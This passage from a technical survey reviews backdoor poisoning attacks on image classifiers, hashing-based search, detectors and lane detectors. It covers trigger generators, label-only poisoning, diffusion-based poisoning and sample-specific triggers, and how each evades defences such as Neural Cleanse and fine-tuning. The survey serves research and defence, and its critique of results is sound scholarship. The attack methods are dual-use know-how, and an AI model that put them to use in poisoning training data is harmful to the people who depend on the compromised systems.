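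The low score for BadNets is harder to accept, because Gao and colleagues got 0.998 from the same attack on ImageNet at the same 5% rate. The code length, hashing method, patch and choice of queries differed between the two papers, and queries from unfamiliar categories may have made the task harder for a plain square. Even so, the wide gap makes Hu and colleagues' table weak evidence that dirty-label patches perform badly on search models. The comparison with Turner's attack is more informative, since both methods kept the labels correct and used the same poison rate.

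### CIBA and the claim to be first

Hu and colleagues describe BadHash as the first backdoor attack on search by deep hashing, but Gao and colleagues had posted a preprint on one, CIBA, in 2021, the year before. Like BadHash, CIBA keeps all labels correct, but its trigger is a visible patch in the bottom right corner. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that BadHash was the first to combine correct labels with an invisible trigger in this setting.

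Like Turner's attack, CIBA adds faint noise to pictures of the target class and then puts the patch on top, so that the model relies on the patch. Gao and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial noise does this poorly in search models. It moves the code of every target picture far from the original, but in a similar way, so the codes stay close together. For example, flipping every bit of two binary codes moves each as far as possible but leaves the distance between them unchanged. The model can still learn the class as one compact cluster without using the patch.

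Their solution is to scatter the pictures as well. The noise has to maximise

λ · (average distance between the altered pictures) + (1 − λ) · (average distance of each picture from its original code),

with a limit on the change to any pixel. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, balances the two aims. Once the target pictures have scattered, the patch is the only thing they have in common, and the model has to use it to bring them back together. The attack was relatively weak when λ was 0, which leaves only the ordinary adversarial noise. On two of the three datasets, it worked best with the scattering term alone.

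The patch is also computed, as one fixed pattern optimised so that adding it to any picture moves the picture's code towards the centre of the target class. The attacker finds this centre with Bai and colleagues' voting method. The patch therefore has some effect even on a model without a backdoor, whereas BadHash's noise is aimed at a different class.

A later revision of the CIBA paper compares the two attacks on ImageNet, using 48-bit codes and poisoning 0.6% of the data, or 60 of the 100 pictures in one class. CIBA had a t-MAP of 0.668 and BadHash 0.631. CIBA's lead is small, and it comes from a single target class in a test by CIBA's creators. In the main tests, CIBA's attacker also knows the design of the victim's network. When the attacker used a VGG-11 as the surrogate for other networks, CIBA's t-MAP ranged from 0.359 to 0.621, even with a larger patch and more poisoned pictures.

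### Later attacks on search

Later work uses generated triggers against systems that search for pictures by text and text by pictures. In *BadCM*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker who supplies training data and can poison either the images or the captions. To decide where to add the trigger noise to a picture, they cover each object separately and measure how similar the rest is to the caption. If covering a dog makes the picture much less similar to "a dog on a beach", the dog counts as important. A generator then adds noise to the important objects. Zhang and colleagues expect the model to learn this noise easily because the model already focuses on those regions and the noise interferes with their normal content. BadHash, by contrast, can alter any part of the picture.

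*DarkHash* (Zhou, Deng and colleagues, 2025), whose team includes several of BadHash's creators, returns to a fixed visible patch but does not need the model's original training data. The attacker downloads a trained search model, retrains only its last layers on about 2,000 unrelated pictures, and uploads it again. The retraining keeps the codes of ordinary pictures close to the ones the original model produced and moves patched pictures towards a class in the unrelated set. Another loss aligns each patched picture's neighbours with that class, because a search returns many results.

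The attacker never had the original data, so they cannot choose which class in the victim's database the patch will retrieve. Zhou and colleagues identified the class afterwards by submitting 100 test pictures and checking the top results, then measured t-MAP against it. An attacker using BadHash or CIBA chooses the target beforehand, which is a harder goal.

Zhou and colleagues compared the three attacks and BadNets on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs in 20 categories, using 64-bit codes. BadHash, CIBA and BadNets had access to the original training data:

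| Victim | BadNets | CIBA | BadHash | DarkHash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HashNet, ResNet-50 | 0.680 | 0.864 | 0.885 | 0.903 |
| HashNet, VGG-19 | 0.743 | 0.863 | 0.866 | 0.885 |
| HashNet, AlexNet | 0.516 | 0.796 | 0.802 | 0.811 |
| CSQ, ResNet-50 | 0.738 | 0.864 | 0.813 | 0.891 |
| CSQ, VGG-19 | 0.749 | 0.798 | 0.806 | 0.837 |
| CSQ, AlexNet | 0.580 | 0.682 | 0.701 | 0.739 |

DarkHash had the highest t-MAP every time, although its lead over BadHash was less than two points in all three HashNet tests. BadHash beat CIBA in five of the six comparisons. The exception is doubtful, because CIBA's MAP and t-MAP for the ResNet-50 are identical under HashNet and CSQ, which suggests a copying error. Each team found its own method slightly ahead of its rival's, and the differences are too small to tell which is stronger.

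In this comparison, BadHash also damaged ordinary searches more than in its original tests. With HashNet and a VGG-19, its MAP was 0.618, compared with 0.720 for a clean model and 0.701 for DarkHash. A higher poison rate may explain this. Zhou and colleagues used a 10% rate for DarkHash and say they kept the setup consistent across methods. If that includes the poison rate, they tested BadHash at more than ten times the rate in its original experiments.

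### Untested against defences

Hu and colleagues did not test BadHash against any backdoor defence. The defence tests in the other two deep hashing papers used fixed patches, so their results may not apply to triggers that a generator makes for each image.

Gao and colleagues weakened CIBA by adding random noise during training, a defence taken from privacy protection. A moderate amount brought the t-MAP below 0.40 and lowered MAP only slightly. Larger amounts eliminated the backdoor but ruined ordinary searches. Another defence, which looks for suspicious training examples and makes the model unlearn them, cut the t-MAP to 0.227 but also cut MAP from about 0.68 to 0.419.

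When Zhou and colleagues removed 60% of the parameters from a model with a DarkHash backdoor, search accuracy (MAP) fell from 0.653 to 0.494 and attack success (t-MAP) fell from 0.903 to 0.525. This made the model much worse at searching without stopping the attack. Neural Cleanse didn't detect the backdoor on any of four datasets, but it looks for a small change that sends images to one label, and a search model doesn't output labels. Both teams acknowledge that the defences they tried were designed for classifiers, and Zhou and colleagues say that none yet exists specifically for deep hashing.

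## Can a trigger be a natural feature of the picture?

BadHash, like most of the generators described so far, hides its trigger in faint noise. A generator can instead change something that a viewer would accept as part of the scene, such as the light, the main colour or an object in the background. The change does not have to be faint, because a person who notices it has little reason to suspect it. If the feature already occurs in ordinary photographs, an attacker may be able to plant the backdoor without altering any training image. But an ordinary photograph could then activate the backdoor by accident.

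### Sunset light as a trigger

*Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses a generator that makes any picture look like a photograph taken at sunset. The generator is part of a CycleGAN, a system that learns to convert one kind of image into another without matched examples, which here would be photographs of the same subjects at noon and at sunset. One generator turns ordinary pictures into sunset pictures, a second does the reverse, and two discriminators check whether the results look real. Training also requires a picture that passes through both generators to come back nearly unchanged, which penalises the first generator for losing the subject of the picture.

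The attacker controls training and first relabels sunset versions of the training images as the target class. Across nine pairings of network and dataset, the attack success rate after this step was between 85% and 99.9%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 2.5 percentage points. Each success rate was measured on only 200 test images.

The generated sunset pictures were slightly purple, however, and Cheng and colleagues found that a simple purple filter could also activate the backdoor. The model had learned only a component that all the generated changes shared, and not necessarily how to recognise a sunset. ABS, a defence that looks for single neurons able to change the label, could then detect the backdoor.

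Cheng and colleagues find such shortcuts and train the model not to use them. They first identify the neurons that respond much more strongly to a sunset picture than to the picture it was made from. They then train another network to alter ordinary pictures so that these neurons become very active and the model outputs the target label, while the other neurons and the look of the picture change little. If this works, the network has found a simple change that activates the backdoor, such as the purple tint. The attacker adds the altered pictures to the training set with their correct labels, retrains the model, and repeats the process until the search no longer finds a simple change.

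After several rounds, fewer neurons in the early layers responded strongly to the sunset style. Cheng and colleagues report that ABS, Neural Cleanse and a third scanner failed to detect the finished models. Nguyen and Tran's cross-trigger mode also uses correctly labelled images to teach the model what does not count as the trigger.

The sunset style makes pictures much harder to classify, even for models without a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, these models labelled only 55% to 61% of the sunset pictures correctly, compared with 91% to 93% of the originals. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop to the models never having seen the style in training. That is plausible, but the generator may also have removed useful detail.

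### Relabelling pictures that already contain the trigger

Suppose a dishonest annotator, who can change only labels, relabels the darkest pictures in a dataset as "aeroplane". A model trained on these labels may learn that dark pictures are aeroplanes, and the attacker can later darken any picture to get that label. But the model will also label ordinary dark pictures "aeroplane", so its accuracy on unaltered pictures (clean accuracy) falls. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier attacks of this type often lost more than eight percentage points of clean accuracy to achieve a success rate above 50%.

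Their own attack, Generative Clean-Image Backdoors (GCB), looks for a feature that a model can learn from very few wrong labels. The feature has to meet three conditions:

- Existence: some training images must already have the feature, since the attacker cannot add it.
- Separability: a network must be able to tell images with the feature from images without it easily.
- Irrelevancy: the feature must not be one that identifies a class, or learning it would interfere with the normal task.

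GCB searches for such a feature with a conditional InfoGAN. An InfoGAN is a GAN whose generator also receives a code, and a third network, the recognition network, has to work out the code from the generated image. In GCB, the generator G takes a real picture x, its label y and a code c, which is 0 or 1, and produces a new version x̂ = G(x, c, y). The discriminator D estimates the probability that a picture is a real member of its class. The recognition network Q estimates the probability of each code. The objective is

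min over G and Q, max over D: E[log D(x, y)] + E[log(1 − D(x̂, y))] − λ · E[log Q(c | x̂, y)].

E is the average over pictures and codes, and λ is the weight of the last term. The first two terms are the usual adversarial loss for a generator and a discriminator. They help meet the existence condition because the discriminator could learn to reject anything the generator produced that never occurs in real pictures.

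The last term encourages separability. If the recognition network Q can only guess, it gives the correct code a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the two versions of a picture differ clearly and Q gives the correct code a probability of 0.95, the loss falls to 0.05. The generator and Q both train to reduce this loss, so the generator learns to make versions that Q can tell apart.

To encourage irrelevancy, all three networks receive the label, and the code is random and independent of the label. The code therefore cannot stand for a class such as "frog" or "ship", so the generator has to express it through variation within each class. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this encourages an irrelevant feature but does not guarantee one.

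The attacker does not choose the feature. On most datasets, the system used colour, sometimes combined with position or contrast. On MNIST it used the thickness of the pen strokes, and on a set of celebrity faces it used the background colour. Changing the training settings sometimes produced a different feature, such as a frame around the picture.

### Choosing the images and activating the backdoor

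Once the networks are trained, the attacker applies Q to the real training images and gives each one a score:

s(x, y) = Q(c = 1 | x, y) − Q(c = 0 | x, y)

If Q gives code 1 a probability of 0.98 for one picture and 0.60 for another, their scores are 0.96 and 0.20. The attacker relabels the highest-scoring pictures as the target class without changing any pixels. Xu and colleagues calculate the poison rate as a share of the images outside the target class. CIFAR-10 has 45,000 of these for any target, so a rate of 1% means 450 wrong labels and 0.1% means 45.

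Unlike BadHash, which puts its generator's output into the training set, GCB uses its generator only at test time. To activate the backdoor, the attacker generates the version of a new picture with code 1, G(x, 1, y).

The generator needs the picture's true label y, which the attacker supplied in all the experiments. An attacker who picks a photograph by hand can label it by looking at it. An attacker would have to estimate each label to alter a stream of unseen pictures automatically, and Xu and colleagues did not test how well the attack works with estimated labels.

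### A lower bound on the success rate

The victim model never trains on the generator's pictures, so it isn't obvious that they should activate the backdoor. Xu and colleagues prove that

attack success rate ≥ 1 − δ − ε.

Here δ is the probability that the victim model fails to give the target label to a real picture of the kind the attacker selected for relabelling, and ε is the total variation distance between the distributions of those real pictures and the generated ones. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one set of pictures. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

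Suppose δ is 0.02 and ε is 0.05. The model assigns a real picture of the selected kind to the target label with probability 0.98. For a generated picture, this probability can differ by at most 0.05, so the attack succeeds at least 93% of the time.

The bound is correct but guarantees little unless ε is small, and Xu and colleagues do not measure ε. With ε = 0.6, the guarantee in the example drops to 38%. Their explanation of why the attack escapes many defences suggests that ε is not small. They think the relabelled training pictures show the feature rather weakly, while the generated pictures show it strongly. If so, the two groups differ considerably, and the attack succeeds because a strong version of a learned feature is easy to recognise, which the bound does not capture.

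### How well GCB works

Xu and colleagues give a headline success rate of 97.9% on CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of 0.5%, with less than one point of clean accuracy lost. A more detailed table in the same paper gives 100% at that rate, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The table also shows how much the attack depends on the dataset:

| Poison rate | Success, CIFAR-10 | Success, CIFAR-100 |
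|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 96.7% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 92.1% |
| 0.1% | 98.5% | 45.9% |

The loss of clean accuracy may be slightly larger than in the paper's headline result. At a poison rate of 1%, the CIFAR-10 victim model had a clean accuracy of 92.6%, compared with 93.9% for a clean model in another of the paper's tests.

An annotator may handle only part of a dataset. When the attacker could see a tenth of the training images, GCB succeeded 90.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, where it lowered clean accuracy by 0.15 points, and 68.2% of the time on CIFAR-100. The paper does not state a poison rate for this test, but its default is 1%. With the same access, FLIP, an earlier attack that also changes only labels, succeeded 20.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 1.3% on CIFAR-100.

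GCB also depends less on the victim model's architecture. With a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, it succeeded 100% of the time at a 1% poisoning rate, compared with 3.4% for FLIP at 3%. It was less successful on photographs with several labels each. At a 5% poisoning rate, it succeeded 67.5% and 70.1% of the time on two such datasets, compared with 87.5% and 85.2% for an older attack. However, the older attack damaged ordinary predictions far more for the class whose images it relabelled.

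Removing the discriminator cut attack success on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 9.0% at a 1% poisoning rate. Without the recognition loss, Xu and colleagues had to choose a feature themselves, and relabelling the darkest images gave 42.9% success.

When the generator did not receive the labels, the attack still succeeded 98.9% of the time, but the generator tended to turn every picture into much the same pattern. A network trained on these altered pictures with their correct labels classified only 14.3% of them correctly, compared with 91.2% when the generator received the labels. The label input therefore mainly preserves the content of the picture and matters much less for the success of the attack.

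### GCB against defences

Xu and colleagues describe GCB as resilient to most existing defences. In their main CIFAR-10 comparison, six of nine defences left attack success at 100%. Neural Cleanse scored the backdoored models below its alarm threshold, and CleanLab, a tool for finding labelling errors, did not isolate the relabelled images. Compressing or shifting the test images lowered clean accuracy but left attack success at 98% or higher.

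Six other results in the paper are much less favourable to the attacker:

| Defence | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 100% |
| MSPC | CIFAR-10 | 91.5% | 23.9% |
| Prototype-guided defence | CIFAR-10 | 85.5% | 21.1% |
| SAU | CIFAR-10 | 90.6% | 5.4% |
| FT-SAM | CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 1.8% |
| None | CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 96.7% |
| DBD | CIFAR-100 | 62.1% | 1.3% |
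| CGD | CIFAR-100 | 68.6% | 0.0% |

MSPC looks for training images whose predicted label stays the same when their pixel values are scaled up. The other five defences avoid relying on the attacker's labels in some way. FT-SAM, SAU and the prototype-guided defence use 2,500 images that the defender knows to be clean and correctly labelled. DBD first learns from the images without labels, which Xu and colleagues suggest may explain its success. CGD, a defence by several of GCB's creators, checks the labels using CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions.

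An attack that works only through wrong labels should be vulnerable to a defender who has another source of information about what the images show. How the defender uses clean images also matters, since another defence with the same 2,500 images left attack success at 97.4%.

### Objects drawn into the picture

An attacker who can alter images has a wider choice of natural triggers. Wang and colleagues used red flowers and strawberries, both in edited pictures and as real objects, and they automated the choice of object and the editing. They used a language model to list common objects that would look natural with every class in the dataset. A generative image-editing model then added the chosen object to each picture, with a position, size and lighting that suited the scene. Finally, a model that handles both images and text checked that the object was present and fitted the background,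 and rejected pictures went back for another attempt.

At a 5% poison rate with a ResNet-18, these triggers succeeded 89.7% to 95.7% of the time on the edited test images of dogs and food, compared with 99.6% for a fixed patch. Clean accuracy was one to three points higher than with the patch. The method also worked on object detectors. At a 10% poison rate, inserting a lemon or beach ball caused up to 97.6% of the detected objects to disappear from the output.

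Real flowers activated the backdoor in Wang and colleagues' physical tests, so the model could assign the target label to an ordinary photograph of a dog with a red flower, even with no attacker involved. Measuring clean accuracy will not reveal this if the test set contains few such photographs.

*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to lane detectors, which find the lane markings in a camera image so that a car can follow them. A patch of mud or a traffic cone on the road is meant to make the detector miss the lanes, shift them sideways or rotate them. The attacker can alter the training data and knows which detector the victim will use.

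The attacker first decides where to put the object, using the gradients of a similar detector:

M(i, j) = Σₖ |∂L/∂x(i, j, k)|

The score for pixel (i, j) is the sum of the absolute gradients of the detector's error L with respect to each colour channel k. If the three gradients are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, the pixel scores 0.8. The attacker places the object on the part of the road with the highest total score. Compared with random placement, this raised attack success by an average of 3.2 points on one detector and 6.1 on another.

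A diffusion model then draws the object. Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each of many steps, and they can also fill in a selected region of an existing picture. Liao and colleagues add two losses that penalise changes to the lane markings and to the surroundings. Without these losses, the model sometimes bent the markings or left a nearby vehicle incomplete.

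The paper tested the attack on four detectors, with 10% of the training images poisoned. With mud as the trigger, the average success rate was 66.5% to 76.4% on city streets and 80.7% to 95.4% on motorways. The paper claims an average improvement of 10.87% over earlier attacks, but the average lead over the best earlier attack in each test was only 5.8 percentage points. The score for rotated lanes may also overstate the attack's success. It counts the lane points that land close to where the attacker wants them, and a small rotation hardly moves the points near the pivot, so some of an unaffected detector's points would count too.

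On 100 photographs of real cones on closed roads, the attack that shifts lanes sideways succeeded 57% of the time. Simulated rain, blur or partial covering lowered the success rate to between 45% and 49%. Retraining a model backdoored with a mud trigger on clean data reduced attack success only from 74.2% to 63.7%. Removing 400 of the 512 neurons in the model's last convolutional layer reduced attack success to 15.9%, but also cut accuracy on clean images from 74.2% to 21.2%.

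### Generated images with a fixed trigger

A poisoned image can come from a generative model and still carry the same trigger as every other. The internal trigger that Xiang and colleagues put into generated training images, in an attack called InvLBA, is an example. Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, works on a compressed version of the picture, called its latent representation. Partway through the noise removal, InvLBA changes each latent value z to

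z′ = (1 + w)z + b.

The attacker adjusts w and b until a surrogate classifier gives the resulting pictures the target label, then uses the same w and b for every picture. Suppose w is 0.1 and b is 0.2 at some position. A value of 1 in one picture becomes 1.3, a change of 0.3, while a value of −0.5 in another becomes −0.35, a change of 0.15. The remaining steps turn these into different pixel changes, so the residual varies between pictures even though w and b stay the same. A cap on the change keeps the trigger faint.

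With 20% of the target class poisoned, the attack succeeded 98.3% of the time on a small subset of CIFAR-10 but only 39.9% of the time on a dataset with 196 classes of car. Its success rate averaged 71.7% over six datasets, compared with 25.3% for the best competing attack.

The tests may have put the competing attacks at an unusual disadvantage. COMBAT, which had nearly always succeeded on the full CIFAR-10, succeeded only 10.8% of the time on the subset, with its 100 real pictures per class. The results also fit poorly with Xiang and colleagues' theory that an attack works better when its trigger makes target pictures harder to recognise. On their ImageNet subset, a clean model's confidence was higher for pictures with the InvLBA trigger (0.38) than for real photographs with pixel triggers (0.33), yet InvLBA succeeded far more often.

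Neural Cleanse did not flag InvLBA on any of three datasets, so evading this defence does not show that a backdoor's trigger is input-specific. Purifying the training images with another diffusion model lowered attack success by 16 to 21 percentage points, but it remained above 50%.

*Data-Chain Backdoor* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a less direct attack, in which the attacker never touches the victim's data. The attacker publishes a diffusion model trained on pictures in which the target class carries a trigger. The victim downloads the model and asks it for ordinary pictures of each class to enlarge a training set. The generated pictures of the target class have the correct label but also contain the trigger, so a classifier trained on them acquires the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the victim's classifiers were slightly more accurate than one trained without the generated pictures,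 so the victim would have little reason for suspicion.

Lu and colleagues compared this with poisoning the training set directly, at a 5% rate in both cases:

| Trigger | Direct poisoning | Through the diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Faint stripes, same on every image | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| Narcissus, one optimised noise pattern | 98.8% | 63.3% |
| COMBAT, noise computed for each image | 97.7% | 75.0% |

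They conclude that simple triggers survive the process better than finely detailed ones, and the table supports this. It also suggests that fine detail is a bigger obstacle than variation between images, since the fixed Narcissus pattern lost more than COMBAT's varying noise.

Training a large diffusion model from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Lu and colleagues also retrained an existing copy of Stable Diffusion. With COMBAT's noise and ordinary retraining, the backdoor reached the victim's classifier only 2.5% of the time. Changing the retraining objective raised this to 26.4%. They then replaced the separate noise for each image with a single pattern, the average of the generator's output over many pictures of the target class. Averaging mainly keeps what the separate patterns have in common. They also trained the averaged pattern to survive blurring, and with these changes the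 success rate rose to 46.5%.

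## How can a model learn a trigger that changes with every image?

A network can learn a fixed patch because the same pattern accompanies the same label in many training images. When every poisoned image carries its own trigger, no pattern recurs. Nguyen and Tran's attack also worked on new images with new triggers, so their classifiers had learned something that carried over from one trigger to the next rather than memorising the poisoned images.

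The usual explanation is that the same fixed generator makes every trigger, so anything its outputs have in common gives the victim model a regularity to detect. Networks routinely learn to label two photographs "cat" even though the images may have hardly a pixel in common. *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier attacks with changing triggers in a similar way, as relying on variety in the training data or on a mechanism that stays the same in training and in use. The paper asserts this without testing it, and the claim leaves open what the outputs have in common.

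### What changing triggers can share

The simplest possibility is that every trigger shares a component, as in the four-pixel example. Averaging many residuals would reveal it. Measurements support this for some attacks. Cheng and colleagues' sunset generator tinted its pictures purple, and a plain purple filter also activated the backdoor. Lu and colleagues averaged COMBAT's noise over many pictures, and the average could still plant a backdoor.

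Triggers can also share a property without sharing a component. *BppAttack*, by Wang, Zhai and Ma, reduces the number of brightness levels in each colour channel, normally 256. With 32 levels, the permitted values are about 8.2 apart, so a pixel at 100 moves down to 98.7 and a pixel at 104 moves up to 106.9. Over many pictures, the increases and decreases roughly cancel out, so averaging the residuals reveals little. But every poisoned image uses only the 32 permitted values, which ordinary photographs rarely do, and a network can learn to detect that.

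This example also shows how a trigger can follow a general rule and still fail on another image. Adding the first pixel's change of −1.3 to the second pixel gives 102.7, which is not a permitted value. Nguyen and Tran's classifiers mostly did not respond to triggers taken from other images, so they must have learned some rule about how a trigger fits its image rather than a component common to all triggers. Their results do not show what that rule is.

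In BppAttack, the attacker controls training, and the attack succeeded at least 99.8% of the time on four datasets. On CIFAR-10, it still worked with 64 brightness levels but weakened with 128, where rounding changes a pixel by at most about one of the original levels. This fits the explanation, since the shared property is very faint at 128 levels.

### How many examples the model needs

If the model learns a shared property, an attack should need more poisoned images when that property is harder to detect. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, provide a useful comparison. Their Density-aware Sample-specific Attack (DSA) uses a generator that changes no pixel by more than 4 levels out of 255. They tested it and several older attacks on CIFAR-10, with an attacker who supplies only data:

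| Attack | Trigger | Success, 5% poisoned | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fixed patch | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended | Fixed faint pattern | 100% | 97.4% | 92.0% |
| Hidden string | Noise computed for each image | 98.1% | 84.1% | 48.3% |
| BppAttack | Fewer brightness levels | 98.3% | 12.8% | 5.1% |
| DSA | Noise computed for each image | 100% | 100% | 97.8% |

At a poison rate of 5%, or 2,500 images, every attack in the table works. With 250 images, the fixed patch still works every time, but the hidden string works less than half the time. DSA's triggers also differ between images, yet they work almost as well with 250 images as with 2,500, so variation alone cannot explain the drop. The amount of data an attack needs seems to depend more on how easily a network can detect what the triggers share.

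BppAttack's scores are low partly because it is designed for an attacker who can change the training procedure, whereas Wang and colleagues trained the victim model the same way for every attack in the table.

### Why it helps to make poisoned images unlike clean ones

DSA's design comes from a calculation of what an ideal classifier would learn from poisoned data. This Bayes-optimal classifier gives each label exactly the probability that the label has, for that image, in the population from which the training data comes. Let p(x) be the density of clean images at x, which measures how common such images are, q(x) the density of triggered images, and ρ the poison rate. If x turns up in the training data, the probability that it is a poisoned image is

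w(x) = ρ·q(x) / [(1 − ρ)·p(x) + ρ·q(x)].

Every poisoned image has the target label. If a clean classifier gives x the target label with probability c(x), the ideal classifier trained on poisoned data does so with probability c(x) + (1 − c(x))·w(x). The attacker then wants to keep two averages small:

- the increase in target-label probability on clean images, which is the average of (1 − c)·w over clean images
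- the failure rate on triggered images, which is the average of (1 − c)·(1 − w) over triggered images

So w should be close to 0 for clean images and close to 1 for triggered ones. Suppose the poison rate is 1% and the attacker adds a trigger to a picture of a dog. A clean classifier would never give this picture the target label. If the resulting image is equally common among clean and triggered images, w is 0.01, and the ideal classifier gives the target label a probability of 1%. If it is 10,000 times rarer among clean images than among triggered ones, w is 0.01 / (0.000099 + 0.01), or about 0.99, and the probability rises to 99%.

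Clean accuracy also benefits. If the same ratio holds for all triggered images, only one clean image in 10,000 falls in the region they occupy, so the backdoor affects almost no clean images. Placing triggered images in what Wang and colleagues call low-density regions, where clean images are rare, therefore serves both of the attacker's aims.

In this calculation, the triggers can all look different, as long as the triggered images occupy a region where clean images are rare. This answers the puzzle for an ideal classifier, which already has the exact densities, and the formulas follow rigorously from that assumption. A real network has to work out where the region lies from a few hundred examples, and the calculation does not explain how it does so.

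The argument also applies to a fixed patch. Clean photographs with a white square in exactly the same corner are very rare, so w is close to 1 for patched images too. The analysis explains why either kind of trigger can succeed without harming clean accuracy, but gives no reason to expect a computed trigger to do better.

### DSA after fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues expect the advantage to appear when a defender fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on trusted clean images to remove a possible backdoor. They argue that clean images provide little corrective information about regions where such images hardly occur. Their main test used feature shift tuning (FST), a fine-tuning defence, with a clean set 2% as large as the poisoned dataset. The table compares DSA with the most successful of six other attacks that poison only the data:

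| Dataset | DSA after FST: 5% / 1% / 0.5% poisoned | Best other attack after FST |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% / 96.7% / 100% | 1.5% / 0.2% / 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.8% / 79.4% / 60.2% | 13.8% / 8.6% / 5.2% |
| German traffic signs | 52.3% / 40.2% / 71.3% | 0.6% / 0.4% / 0.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 55.8% / 43.3% / 31.5% | 6.8% / 3.1% / 1.3% |

DSA leads by 30 to almost 100 percentage points across the table's twelve comparisons. The paper's abstract inaccurately gives the lead as 50 to 85 points, a range that includes only five of the twelve. It also gives a success rate above 99% before any defence, although individual results go down to 97.8%.

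The hidden-string attack survived some kinds of fine-tuning better than DSA. On the traffic signs at a 5% poison rate, it still succeeded 90.1% and 88.4% of the time after two simpler fine-tuning methods, compared with 74.8% and 69.1% for DSA. The hidden-string attack has no density objective, so other properties of a trigger can also make a backdoor last. Pruning, which removes suspicious neurons, had almost no effect on DSA, but SampDetox, a defence that removes triggers from images, cut DSA's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 17.0%.

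The measurements of DSA's persistence are stronger than the explanation for it. Wang and colleagues attribute the persistence to where triggered images lie in the model's learned representation, but their formulas describe the density of the images themselves. Another possible cause is that DSA's objective favours triggers that push a clean classifier towards the target label, both through the factor 1 − c and through a separate term with a small weight. This effect does not depend on the backdoor, so it could remain after fine-tuning removes the backdoor.

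One of the paper's tests fits this alternative. Wang and colleagues made CIFAR-10 triggers with five clean classifiers of decreasing size. The attack's success rate before defence stayed above 99%, but after one fine-tuning method it was 78.7% with the largest classifier and 12.9% with the smallest. A better classifier may produce adversarial noise that works on more models. Testing the triggers on a victim model trained only on clean data would help separate the two explanations, but the main experiments do not include this.

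### Triggers that were never in the training data

In Lilith, the victim trains on images that all carry one fixed trigger, which Feng and colleagues call the anchor. The attacker later uses a family of different triggers that never appeared in training. The attacker supplies only data and designs both the anchor and the family on a surrogate model.

In the main CIFAR-10 test, with 1% of the data poisoned, success depended strongly on how the attacker chose the new triggers:

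| Trigger at test time | Attack success |
|---|---|
| The anchor | 99.5% |
| New triggers from a trained generator | 97.1% |
| Random variations, filtered to match the anchor's representation | 93.5% |
| Random variations, unfiltered | 75.0% |
| Variations outside the chosen set of directions | 10.1% |

The filtering step keeps only variations that the surrogate represents much as it does the anchor. It raised success from 75.0% to 93.5% without a trained generator, so matching the anchor's representation matters more than how the attacker produces the triggers. Across 75 combinations of dataset, network and poison rate, new triggers from the family succeeded at least 90% of the time on average.

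These results suggest that the victim model learns to associate the target label with a region of its internal representation rather than with one exact pattern. Any image moved into that region gets the target label, even if its pixels change in a different way. Input-specific triggers may therefore share a regularity only in the network's representation and not in the residuals.

Feng and colleagues also prove a condition under which a new trigger must work. Suppose the target label's score at the centre of the anchor's cluster is 6 higher than any other, and no score changes by more than 1 per unit of distance. The lead can then shrink by at most 2 per unit, so the target label wins anywhere within a distance of 3. Now suppose images with a new trigger cluster around a point 1.2 from the anchor's centre, and 99% of them lie within 1.5 of that point. Those 99% are at most 2.7 from the anchor's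 centre, so the new trigger must succeed at least 99% of the time. If the new cluster's centre were 2 away, the total would be 3.5 and the theorem would give no guarantee, although the attack might still work.

The proof assumes that the victim model forms such a cluster and that distances in the surrogate are a good guide to distances in the victim. Feng and colleagues do not estimate how fast the scores change in their networks, so they cannot calculate the guarantee for any model they tested. The evidence that real networks behave this way comes from their experiments.

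Networks do not always generalise so broadly from one trigger. In tests by Li, Zhai and colleagues, moving a small square by two or three pixels cut attack success by more than half. Lilith's anchor is designed to produce a compact cluster with room around it, which an arbitrary patch may not do. As with DSA, part of Lilith's success could also come from adversarial effects that would fool a clean model. The triggers shown in the Lilith paper change some pixels by about 27 levels out of 255, and the experiments do not measure how often this family of triggers works on a model without the backdoor.

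### Teaching the model to ignore simpler triggers

A model may learn an easier pattern than the one the attacker intended, as with the purple tint. BppAttack uses contrastive and adversarial training to prevent this. Its contrastive loss treats images with the same label as matches. The attack also computes adversarial noise that makes the model give ordinary images the target label, then adds the noisy images as negative examples, which the loss pushes away from the target class. This teaches the model to respond to the reduced brightness levels rather than to such noise. The contrastive network in BadHash, by comparison, processes only class labels.

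BppAttack gives two reasons for contrastive training. It claims that with the ordinary classification loss, training hardly converges because the trigger is so faint, and that the model learns an imprecise version of the trigger. The paper's experiment supports only the second claim. Neural Cleanse flagged a model trained with the ordinary loss but not one trained with the contrastive method. This suggests that the first model did learn a backdoor, but one that a simpler pattern could activate.

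The DSA comparison also casts doubt on the convergence claim. The shared procedure suggests that the victim models there were trained without contrastive training, yet BppAttack succeeded 98.3% of the time at a 5% poison rate. It mostly failed at 1%, so contrastive training might still help at that rate, but the BppAttack ablation does not test this.

### Learning a trigger without labels

In self-supervised learning, a network called an encoder learns to represent pictures without using labels. A user then trains a small classifier on the encoder's outputs. To plant a backdoor, the attacker has to make the encoder represent triggered pictures like pictures of the target class, so that the user's classifier mistakes them for that class.

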